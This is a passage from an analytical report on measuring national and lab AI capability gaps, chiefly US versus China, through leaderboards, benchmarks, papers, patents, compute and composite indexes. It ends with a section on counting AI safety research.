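Stanford HAI also reports that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top several times since early 2025, but in its example the Chinese model did not take the lead. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400 points, just behind OpenAI's o1 at 1,405.

A 56% win rate means that voters found the two models nearly equally good. It is weaker evidence of how they compare on difficult work, because many people ask questions that several models answer well. In May 2023, GPT-4 led Vicuna-13B, a far weaker open model, by 174 points, which implies that users still preferred Vicuna in 27% of comparisons.

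Epoch AI's seven-month figure instead measures how long Chinese developers take to match a score that an American model has already reached. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 144.6 in December 2025, seven and a half months after OpenAI's o3 passed that score. Epoch AI found that the delay since 2023 had ranged from four to 14 months. Both headlines can therefore rest on accurate data, because Chinese models had nearly caught up in what ordinary users prefer but remained more than half a year behind on harder tests.

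### Newer estimates

Arena's text ranking led to another dramatic headline in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model ranked above Claude Opus 4.8.

Government testers find larger gaps. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests on Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026), and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers both models. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate and the view of Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University.

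| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models on the ECI since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in five subject areas | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models on cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Both models and closed models on cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
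| Zhang Yaqin | Chinese and American models generally | 2 to 3 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Top Chinese and American models | About 3% |

The lag in months for GLM-5.2 is calculated from release dates. CAISI found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

These estimates suggest that the gap was roughly four to eight months in mid-2026. It may be narrowing in cybersecurity, where UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. A lag in months is easier to interpret than a percentage, but it doesn't show how much progress was made in that time. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year for the top ECI score, the eight-point gap in the table would amount to seven months rather than four. A model can also seem closer to the frontier when compared with earlier models than with the current leader. Kimi K2.6, released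 in April 2026, scored 151.6, which Gemini 3 Pro had exceeded five months before, but GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi and scored 159.4.

Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for the gap between US and Chinese AI models fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and about 3% in the autumn. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported a value in between. China Daily's article does not identify the score behind the percentages, so readers cannot tell whether Chinese models improved that much or the tests became too easy to separate the leading models.

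How Kimi K3 compares with American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week after Kimi K3 was announced, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published joint cybersecurity tests. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

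The joint tests covered only cybersecurity, so they do not show that Kimi was equally far behind in other areas. The estimate of its overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* reports that a preliminary, unofficial ECI score put Kimi exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. That fits steady Chinese progress better than a sudden end to the American lead.

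### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer separate them. Stanford HAI notes that the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from about 60% of the human baseline to nearly 100% within a year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. It also lists 100% on ExploitBench, where the leading American models had averaged 76% in July. Some tests can still separate models, such as OSWorld 2.0, which measures computer use and on which OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra.

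Saturation makes gaps between models look smaller than they are. Under the ECI formula, models with ECI scores of 140 and 150 would score 25% and 72% on ARC-AGI, while models at 165 and 175, also ten points apart, would score 98.4% and 99.8%. When scores are this close, chance can reverse the order. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

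Faulty questions also make high scores harder to interpret. Stanford HAI reports that 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are invalid, but the error rate for the whole test is probably much lower. The label on Stanford HAI's chart is "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that reviewers confirmed as faulty.

### Contamination and training for the test

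If a model's training data contains test questions, which researchers call contamination, the model can score well by recalling the answers. A developer can also deliberately train a model on problems that resemble a benchmark's, which raises the score more than the underlying ability.

CAISI tried to reduce both problems by using some unpublished tests and choosing its tests before it saw the results. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with models from two months earlier, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, from eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by 460 points, so its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. The table shows seven of the nine tests.

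| Test | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly not | 79% | No result | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | Yes | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 79% | 74% | 74% |
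| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | Yes | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME (school competition mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 90% | 97% |

CAISI's results are good evidence that developers' choice of benchmarks flatters their models, but weak evidence that DeepSeek trained for the public tests more than American labs do. In software engineering, DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by seven points on the public test and by 34 on the private one, PortBench, which looks like evidence of training for the test. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same results as DeepSeek on both, so PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. The widest gap of all is on a public test, the hacking challenges.

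Outsiders cannot check CAISI's private questions, and CAISI's parent department also enforces the export controls on China. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up less likely. Set-up can change scores considerably. For example, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a special prompt from its developer, Z.ai.

### Selective submission

Leaderboards can reward a lab for choosing what to submit. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on Arena that it had tuned for conversation, and the public version later ranked much lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before launching Llama 4. Critics also suggested that Meta had trained on test data, which the company disputed.

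Testing many variants raises the best rating through luck alone. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the top one will be rated about 20 points too high, which is half the gap between Claude and Dola-Seed. Singh and colleagues also found that extra data from Arena's users improves a model's performance on Arena-style tests, so a high rating partly reflects access to that data.

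### Distillation from rival models

Distillation complicates the link between a model's score and its maker's ability, because a lab can train its model on the outputs of a rival's stronger one and gain much of that model's ability at lower cost. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for restrictions on Chinese AI, so it had a reason to emphasise this explanation. *On Kimi K3* also attributes some, but not all, of the strength of Moonshot's model to distillation from Claude.

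Distillation does not make a model's benchmark scores false, since the model can still do the tasks it was tested on. It matters more for forecasts, because a lab that depends on copying a stronger model can follow closely behind it but cannot easily overtake it, and would slow down if rivals found ways to block the copying.

### Tests on real work

Some evaluators have moved from exam-style questions to tasks that people do at work. Stanford HAI reports that models score between 60% and 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. The top 15 models can be as little as three percentage points apart, so these tests barely separate the leaders. Stanford HAI also warns that strong benchmark results do not always carry over to real use.

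METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. To estimate the horizon, METR times people on a range of tasks, records which ones the model completes, and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR put the longest horizon at just under an hour and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

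A time horizon has a true zero, so ratios between horizons are meaningful, unlike ratios between Arena ratings. If horizons double every seven months, a developer seven months behind the leader would have a horizon half as long. The tasks are mostly software tasks, though, so a horizon is weak evidence of ability in law, medicine or persuasion. Longer tasks are also expensive to time, because skilled people have to spend days on each one.

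### Models that outsiders cannot test

Nearly all model counts and benchmark rankings leave out unreleased models, even though these models are part of frontier capability. Epoch AI's 2026 data list Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as "unreleased", with no ECI score. Unreleased models can appear in such lists only if their labs announce them.

CAISI's July tests included both Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had at first given only to selected partners, and Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy.

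| Test | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 80.1% | 60.7% |
| ExploitBench | 57.2% | 38.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 89.6% | 87.1% |

A ranking of public models would have understated Anthropic's ability by about 20 points on the first two tests. CAISI also ran the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. Ordinary customers get versions that refuse more requests, so public tests of those versions can understate what the models can do.

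Labs can measure their own unreleased models, but outsiders cannot easily use the results. Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's method for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few tests connect its version to the public one, so scores on the two scales cannot be compared.

Delays before release also affect the measured gap between countries. If American labs typically hold a model for three months before release and Chinese labs hold theirs for one, China's real lag is two months longer than the gap between release dates. Chinese developers of open-weight models probably do release sooner, because their strategy depends on wide use and a model loses value quickly once a rival offers a better one. But no public data give the average delay for either country, and government testers who see models early rarely publish when the lab finished training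 them.

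## How well the indicators agree with one another and with later results

If papers, patents and compute all measured the same underlying strength, they would rank countries and companies similarly, and rankings from a few years ago would have predicted today's leaders. Researchers rarely test either idea with numbers. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compares 23 companies on papers, citations, training compute and the spread of their ideas, but gives no correlations between these measures. *An Open-Source Method for Assessing National Scientific and Technological Standing* (Schmid, 2021), a RAND Corporation study, ranks nine countries on four measures and also gives no correlations. *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (Portulans Institute, 2025) reviews how the main indexes are built but leaves out the rankings they produce. The best study of an indicator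 against model performance is still that of Mertens and colleagues, which found that compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across 809 models. The coefficients below are therefore mostly calculated from published figures, on small samples.

### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, the formula is:

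rank correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items ranked. The table applies the formula to the ten companies with the most AI articles in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker*, which covers 691 companies. The patent ranks compare only these ten.

| Company | AI articles | AI patents | Rank by articles | Rank by patents | Squared difference |
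|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 11,213 | 4,387 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Microsoft | 10,706 | 4,146 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| IBM | 7,978 | 9,135 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tencent | 4,915 | 10,493 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Huawei | 4,892 | 4,813 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 4,316 | 2,164 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Amazon | 4,026 | 1,988 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Samsung | 3,534 | 7,228 | 8 | 3 | 25 |
| Intel | 3,038 | 2,191 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Meta | 3,032 | 1,072 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

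The squared differences add up to 80, so the correlation is 1 − 480 ÷ 990 = 0.52. This is moderate agreement, but ten unrelated pairs would produce a coefficient at least this far from zero about one time in eight. Choosing only companies near the top of one list tends to weaken the correlation, so the figure for all 691 companies is probably higher. Most of the disagreement comes from Samsung, Google and Microsoft. The likely reason, given in CSET's *Examining Patent Data in PARAT*, is that some companies put more effort into patenting than into publishing.

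Countries show a similar pattern. Schmid ranks nine of them for 2017 and 2018 by highly cited papers and by patents adjusted for quality, and the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.6. His ranking by collaboration between research organisations has a correlation of only 0.1 with the patent ranking. Japan, for example, comes last in collaboration but third in patents. The study's chart puts Germany seventh in highly cited papers, while its summary table puts it fifth, but using the chart's order barely changes the 0.6 correlation.

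Even two versions of the same indicator can rank countries differently because they use different search terms and counting methods. Schmid finds that the United States had almost twice as many highly cited AI papers as China in 2017 and 2018 (2,005 against 1,033). ASPI, using the same database and the same 10% threshold, finds that China overtook the United States in highly cited machine learning papers in 2017. Schmid searched for only two phrases, "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence", and used full counting, while ASPI used its own undisclosed search terms and fractional counting.

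### Looking back from the leading labs of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models of 2026. A good leading indicator would have placed all three near the top around 2021, or soon after their founding. The Emerging Technology Observatory's company totals cover about ten years up to 2024 or 2025, so they include what the labs published after they became famous, which should make this test easier to pass.

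Only one of the three leading AI labs is among the ten companies with the most AI papers. Google's parent company ranks first, but the Emerging Technology Observatory's *OpenAI* page lists 166 AI articles and a rank of 70th, and its *Anthropic* page lists nine articles and a rank of 262nd. Trends in paper counts would have been no more helpful, because OpenAI's published AI research shrank by 11% between 2020 and 2023, the years in which it went from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

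Patents are an even worse indicator of frontier AI capability. OpenAI ranks 202nd with 28 AI-related filings, and the Observatory classifies none of them as language processing, although OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Google ranks sixth, behind companies including Tencent, IBM, Samsung and Huawei.

IBM and Huawei would have been the most overrated companies, since each ranks in the top five on both lists but neither has a frontier model. Tencent and Samsung also rank in the top eight on both. Paper counts do somewhat better with Chinese developers, because Alibaba, one of the leading makers of open-weight models, ranks sixth by that measure. But no company ranking from 2021 could have included DeepSeek or Moonshot, which did not yet exist. The Emerging Technology Observatory warns that delays in its publication and patent data particularly affect companies that are new or have recently begun to publish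 or patent more.

Citations per paper would have been more useful. The Observatory ranks OpenAI first of all its companies on this measure, with 1,326 citations per AI article, and Anthropic 50th. OpenAI's average includes the attention that followed ChatGPT, but Cottier and colleagues found the same pattern in data that stop in June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. They counted only the citations a paper received in its year of publication and the next three years. They give both a paper count and an average for six companies:

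| Company | AI papers, 2010–2023 | Average citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 |
| DeepMind | 755 | 91 |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 |
| Google, without DeepMind | 10,094 | 43 |
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 |
| Baidu | 1,920 | 19 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.66, so the companies that published most tended to have less cited papers. OpenAI and DeepMind look strongest by average citations, which fits their later results. Meta also ranks high by this measure, but its 2025 models disappointed. On a related measure, citations per author, Cottier and colleagues placed SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for facial recognition, above Microsoft, but SenseTime has not become a frontier lab.

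Database errors can also distort a small lab's citation average. OpenAlex, the database behind the study, initially credited OpenAI with about half of the papers that Cottier and colleagues eventually counted. It also credited OpenAI with a 2017 reprint of AlexNet, a famous 2012 image-recognition paper, because one of the paper's authors had since moved there. The reprint had 18,199 citations, almost as many as the study counted for all of OpenAI's other papers combined. An analyst using the uncorrected records would have reached the right conclusion about OpenAI, but partly because of errors in the data.

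Training compute identified all three leaders by 2023. Epoch AI estimated at the time that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the largest known training run, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, followed by Google's PaLM 2 at 7 × 10²⁴ and Anthropic's Claude 2 at 4 × 10²⁴. Cottier and colleagues could include Anthropic in this comparison, although it was too new for their publication measures. The forecast covers three years rather than five. A five-year forecast would have started in 2021, when Anthropic had only just been founded. Compute would also have missed DeepSeek and Moonshot.

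The earliest sign of Anthropic's strength was probably its staff, many of whom came from OpenAI. An analyst who tracked the people who wrote OpenAI's most cited papers, instead of company totals, could have noticed the new lab before it published anything. This might also have worked for DeepSeek, whose core contributors already had substantial publication records. But it would have produced false alarms, since experienced researchers start many companies that never train a frontier model.

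### Papers as a forecast for countries

China is the best evidence that papers can predict capability. About eight years after it took the lead in ASPI's paper count, its best models were only months behind American ones. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States still had 61 notable models to China's 15 in 2023. By 2025 the count was 50 to 30. A forecast based on paper counts in 2018 would have had the direction right, but it would have taken years to confirm.

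The order of events does not show that papers caused the rise. Over the same years, Chinese companies bought far more chips, American labs published methods that anyone could use, and some Chinese developers learned from the outputs of American models. One country's history is not enough to separate the effects of these causes.

Schmid's ranking of nine countries by highly cited papers in 2017 and 2018 has a correlation of about 0.5 with their ranking by notable models in 2025. This assumes that Germany, India, Japan and Russia, which Stanford HAI does not list, had no notable models. Almost all of the agreement comes from the United States and China, which hold the first two places in both rankings. Among the other seven countries, the correlation is −0.1, which is close to zero.

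A country's rank in highly cited papers can differ widely from its rank in notable AI models. South Korea came eighth of the nine countries in highly cited papers, yet it produced five notable models in 2025, the third-highest total in the world. The Korea Times (2026) reports that the country's science ministry publicised this result together with South Korea's first place in patents per capita. India came fourth in highly cited papers, and Fattorini and colleagues also ranked it first in citations to conference papers in 2023, but it does not appear in the 2025 model list. Britain came third in highly cited papers and produced one notable model.

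Papers therefore seem to predict how countries rank better than how labs rank, but much of their success with countries comes from country size. The United States and China have the two largest economies, so a ranking by national income or electricity use would also have put them in the top two places.

There are still reasons to expect papers to be a better indicator for countries than for companies. Researchers move between employers more often than between countries, so a university's papers can be evidence of talent that a local company later hires. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, grew out of Tsinghua University, and Tsinghua's papers counted toward China's total years before Z.ai had a record of its own. A country's total is also less affected when one company stops publishing. Finally, a country's research base rarely changes as fast as a lab, which can reach the frontier within two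 or three years of its founding.

### How composite rankings work

Composite rankings combine many indicators into one score per country. The best known is Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which in its 2024 edition covered 36 countries and 42 indicators in eight groups, called pillars. Fattorini and colleagues first put each indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

scaled value = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

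They then take a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar and a weighted average of the pillars. The scaling makes every score depend on the leader's figure. In 2023, China's 15 notable models against America's 61 would have given it about 25 points, if the lowest country had none. The 2025 counts would give it 60. China's private investment of $7.8 billion in 2023 would have given it no more than 12 points, because the American figure was $67.2 billion. When the leader raises more money, every other country's score falls even if its own investment stays the same.

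If a country has no figure for an indicator, the tool gives it the median of all countries. A country that reports nothing can therefore outscore one that reports a low number.

Four of the 13 indicators in the research pillar count papers or their citations, so countries that publish heavily gain on several indicators at once. None of the tool's 42 indicators is a benchmark score. The tool measures how much AI activity a country has, which is its definition of "vibrancy", so it is a mistake to quote its results as a ranking of capability.

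Four senior members of the AI Index team set the weights. Each distributed points among the pillars and indicators separately, and the tool uses the median. They considered education and responsible AI important but gave them less weight because the data covered some countries poorly, so the weights partly reflect what is easy to measure. Users can change the weights.

The weights given to two indicators, AI patents and notable models, can change whether China or the United States ranks first. China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States received 12.1%. If the lowest country received none, these shares scale to scores of 100 and 16. For notable models in 2025, China scores 60 and the United States scores 100.

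| Weights | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Patents and models equal | 80 | 58 |
| Models count three times as much as patents | 70 | 79 |

The order changes when models count for slightly more than twice as much as patents. Nothing in the data says whether they should.

The United States led the 2023 ranking, which combines 42 indicators, by so much (70.1 points to China's 40.2) that modest changes in the weights would not have moved it from first place. Lower ranks are far less stable. Only nine points separated Britain in third place from Singapore in tenth, and Fattorini and colleagues warn that slight adjustments can significantly change the order of countries this close. Dividing by population puts Luxembourg first with 46.8 points and the United States third with 27.3.

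*The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), from the trade publication Fierce Network, is more sensitive to weighting. It ranks the United States tenth when all components count equally, third when AI and computing count most, and 11th when physical infrastructure does. China leads with 96 points, and less than four points separate the countries ranked third and tenth.

Scores can also change when a new edition revises the indicators. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and reduced the set of indicators (from 42 to 23 for scoring, according to AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*). India rose from fourth to third although its score fell from 25.5 to 21.6 (the latter figure is from AIgazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete*). China's score fell from 40.2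 to 37.0 while the American score rose from 70.1 to 78.6, even though China's models were catching up at the time. The change in indicators could account for some or all of these movements.

The OECD.AI Index (OECD, 2026) uses 28 indicators to assess how far governments have carried out the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a set of policy principles that its members adopted in 2019. The OECD also fills in missing values and rescales, weights and adds up the indicators. But the index covers member countries, which leaves out China, and a government can follow the Recommendation closely even if its country has no lab near the frontier.

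### Keeping measures apart, or choosing the question first

Schmid's RAND method avoids weights by refusing to produce a single score. It reports four numbers for each country:

- the number of papers in the most-cited 10% worldwide
- collaborations between research organisations, as a share of the maximum possible
- patents, adjusted for the average number of countries in which their owners file
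- the number of organisations that publish or patent in the field

The patent adjustment assumes that owners seek protection abroad only for their better inventions. It cuts China's lead over the United States in AI patents from 5.4:1 to 2.9:1. The collaboration measure is less successful. Schmid's figures imply that he divided every country's collaborations by the same worldwide maximum, so the measure does not adjust for size. Russia has about 126 collaborations per paper, probably because a few papers with hundreds of participating institutions dominate its total.

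For 2017 and 2018, the United States came first on three measures and China came first on patents. Schmid argues that almost any set of weights for combining the measures would have ranked China very highly and hidden its weaker collaboration. He also cites earlier research in which equally standard weighting methods gave significantly different national rankings. Without weights, however, the method gives no overall winner when countries lead on different measures, and a policymaker who wants one will have to weigh the measures informally.

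Keeping the measures separate does not help if they all miss the same work. Schmid excludes fields that keep their discoveries secret or do not release their papers and patents. In 2021 AI did not seem to be such a field. Frontier model development has since become one, so the method now describes academic AI research much better than it describes the leading labs.

Under GAO's 2026 framework, analysts may use a single score but must first decide what it is for. They begin with an outcome policymakers care about, choose indicators that drive it or signal progress towards it, analyse the data, and develop policy options. In GAO's worked example, analysts assess which countries can influence global AI standards. They find that membership of the main international standards body is a poor indicator because only full members can vote, so they use the level of participation instead.

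GAO, which does not publish a ranking of its own, advises analysts to check substitute indicators such as patent counts against other data, look for indicators that overlap, and recalculate the ranking with different weights and different ways of filling gaps. If small changes reorder the countries, the ranking is not robust. This advice is more demanding than the methods behind most published rankings, and it would catch several of the problems above.

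If the framework uses a simple average, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Suppose one country scores 100 on research and 0 on compute, and another scores 50 on both. Both average 50, but only the second could train a large model. The geometric mean (the square root of the two scores multiplied together) gives 0 and 50, which is closer to how frontier development works because papers cannot replace chips.

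GAO advises analysts to check that rankings reflect expert understanding and to investigate when they do not. This catches errors, but an analyst who keeps adjusting the method until experts agree with the result will produce an index that only repeats what experts already believed. In 2021, many experts would have been more surprised to see OpenAI near the top of a ranking than to see IBM there.

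### Rating the indicators

The ratings below are judgements of how well each indicator supports the claim that a lab or country has the strongest models. An indicator with a poor rating may be good for another purpose. Paper counts, for example, are good for measuring a research workforce. Benchmarks have an advantage in this comparison because the later results used to judge the other indicators are largely benchmark scores.

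| Indicator | Coverage | Construct validity | Lag | Resistance to gaming | Distinguishing labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper counts | Fair: many papers have no known country | Poor | One to two years | Poor | Poor |
| Citations | Fair: omit unpublished methods | Poor for totals, fair for averages per paper | Two years or more | Fair for the top 100, poor for the top 10% | Fair for averages per paper, but unstable for small labs |
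| Patents | Fair: totals depend on the classifier | Poor | Two to four years | Poor | Poor |
| Private investment | Poor: omits labs that parent companies fund | Fair | Weeks, but a year or more before it affects models | Fair: announcements overstate spending | Poor |
| Large firms' capital spending | Fair: includes spending unrelated to AI | Fair | Weeks, but a year or more before it affects models | Good | Poor |
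| Compute | Fair: omits some smuggled and rented chips | Good for order, poor for the size of gaps | Months | Good, though owners can hide it | Good |
| Notable model counts | Fair: selected by hand | Fair: weak and strong models count equally | Up to a year | Fair | Fair |
| Benchmark scores | Fair: omit unreleased models | Good until tests saturate | Weeks after release | Fair: better with private tests | Good, except between close rivals |
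| Composite indexes | Good for countries, none for labs | Poor | One to two years | Fair | None |

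## Counting AI safety research

Papers are the most visible product of safety work, so analysts often count them to judge how much attention a country or lab gives to AI risks. The results differ widely. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers the whole research literature, puts safety at about 2% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022. A 2026 study of three leading machine learning conferences finds that safety rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

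### What counts as safety research

CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* describes "AI safety" as a "fuzzy catch-all" and uses it mainly for technical research on unintended AI behaviour. ETO, part of the same Georgetown centre, now uses a much broader definition that covers research that helps AI systems do their intended job in real use with few harmful side effects. This includes alignment (making a system's goals match human intentions), robustness, explainability and unwanted bias. It excludes most privacy research, philosophical arguments about what fairness means, and general improvements in accuracy.

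The conference study defines safety research more narrowly than Stanford HAI, which counts "responsible AI", a category that covers privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. The conference study sorts papers into four classes and counts only those in the first: AI safety, meaning risks from frontier models and from models that pursue unintended goals; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

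| Topic | ETO | Conference study | Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Counts | Counts | Counts if the paper matches a listed keyword |
| Adversarial attacks | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fairness and bias | Counts | Separate class | Counts |
| Explaining a model's decisions | Counts | Separate class | Counts |
| Privacy | Mostly left out | No category | Counts |

A paper on racial bias in hiring software would therefore raise two of the three counts. Some boundaries are also hard to apply. The conference study's largest safety category, with 657 papers, is interpretability, or research on how models work internally. The study puts explainability in another class, although the two fields overlap and many researchers use the words interchangeably.

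### How the classifiers work

To build its classifier, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) had staff label 2,806 articles as safety or not, based on their titles and abstracts. A second person labelled 256 of these, and the two labels agreed 75% of the time. But ETO's published scores imply that about 31% of its test articles were about safety, and two people who each picked 31% of articles at random would agree 57% of the time.

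The researchers then wrote 83 rules, mostly keyword matches, to provisionally label a larger set of articles, and trained a model on those labels. The model reached 73.1% precision and 79.8% recall on the test articles. Its precision on the whole literature is probably lower, because safety articles are much rarer there. For example, if 2,000 of 100,000 AI articles were about safety, the model would find 1,596 of them at the same recall. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other articles, that would add 980 false matches. Its precision would then be 62%, and it would count 2,576 safety articles, 29% more than the true number.

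ETO also used publication year to help identify safety papers. If a recent date makes the safety label more likely, the method itself produces part of the 315% growth that ETO reports between 2017 and 2022.

The conference study covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper from its title and abstract, labelling 2,328 (4.2%) as safety. The researchers published their prompt and the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so readers can check individual decisions, but they did not report the classifier's precision or recall. They acknowledge that the line between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy.

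The study's headline growth figure is sensitive to small errors because it starts from only nine safety papers in 2019. If the model had labelled another 30 of that year's papers as safety, about 1% of the total, the share would have grown about sixfold by 2026 instead of 25-fold. Researchers in 2019 also described their work in different terms, which a model with a 2026 prompt may not recognise as safety.

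According to its appendix, Stanford HAI starts with a keyword search for terms such as "safety", "red teaming" and "fraud detection", but not "alignment". Two of the six conferences it covers offer a rough check on what the search misses. AIES is about AI ethics and society, and FAccT is about fairness, accountability and transparency, so nearly all their papers should count as responsible AI. But Stanford HAI counts only 55% of the papers at AIES and 67% at FAccT.

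A fourth count covers only generative AI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 papers from five companies and six American universities, and identified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research with help from OpenAI's o3-mini model.

| Source | Papers covered | Safety or responsible-AI share |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2017–2022 | About 2% |
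| Conference study | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
| Stanford HAI | AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2025 | 7.6% to 8% at each |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions, 2020 to March 2025 | 12.5% |

Much of the difference comes from the denominator. ETO's total includes papers that apply AI to other subjects, and ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* estimates that medical applications alone make up about 10% of English-language AI research. Few researchers applying AI in these fields would write a safety paper. Conference authors are closer to frontier development, so the conference share better reflects how much attention safety gets from people who could work on advanced models.

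The trends are harder to reconcile. ETO's estimate of the safety share stayed near 2% in its next update, and Stanford HAI describes the share at general conferences as flat since 2019, while the conference study finds a steep rise. All three could be roughly right if safety research has moved from older topics, such as fairness and attacks on image classifiers, to the risks of large language models. The broad definitions used by ETO and Stanford HAI would count both kinds of work, while the conference study's narrow definition would count mostly the newer kind.

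### Safety papers by country

ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors and 6,772 with Chinese authors for 2019 to 2024. Annual output grew by 66% in the United States and 365% in China over the period. If each country's output grew at a steady rate, these totals imply about 2,500 American and 2,100 Chinese articles in 2024, and China would have moved slightly ahead in 2025.

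The American share of safety articles fell from 30% to 21% between ETO's updates, probably for reasons that have little to do with research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 13,500 of them American. The current page covers 2019 to 2024. Because 2024 had more American papers than 2018, the American total should have risen, but it is about 1,700 lower. The most likely cause is that ETO adopted what it calls more accurate data on authors' institutions before the latest update. China's share stayed at 12%.

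The United States also led among the most-cited 10% of safety articles in the 2018–2023 data, of which 44% had American authors and 18% had Chinese authors. The ratio is about the same for all safety articles, so the American lead did not depend on a large number of rarely cited papers.

Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones between 2017 and 2021. Both the safety and overall AI counts exclude articles that appear only in Chinese, which affects China's total more than its percentage.

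### The responsible-AI reversal

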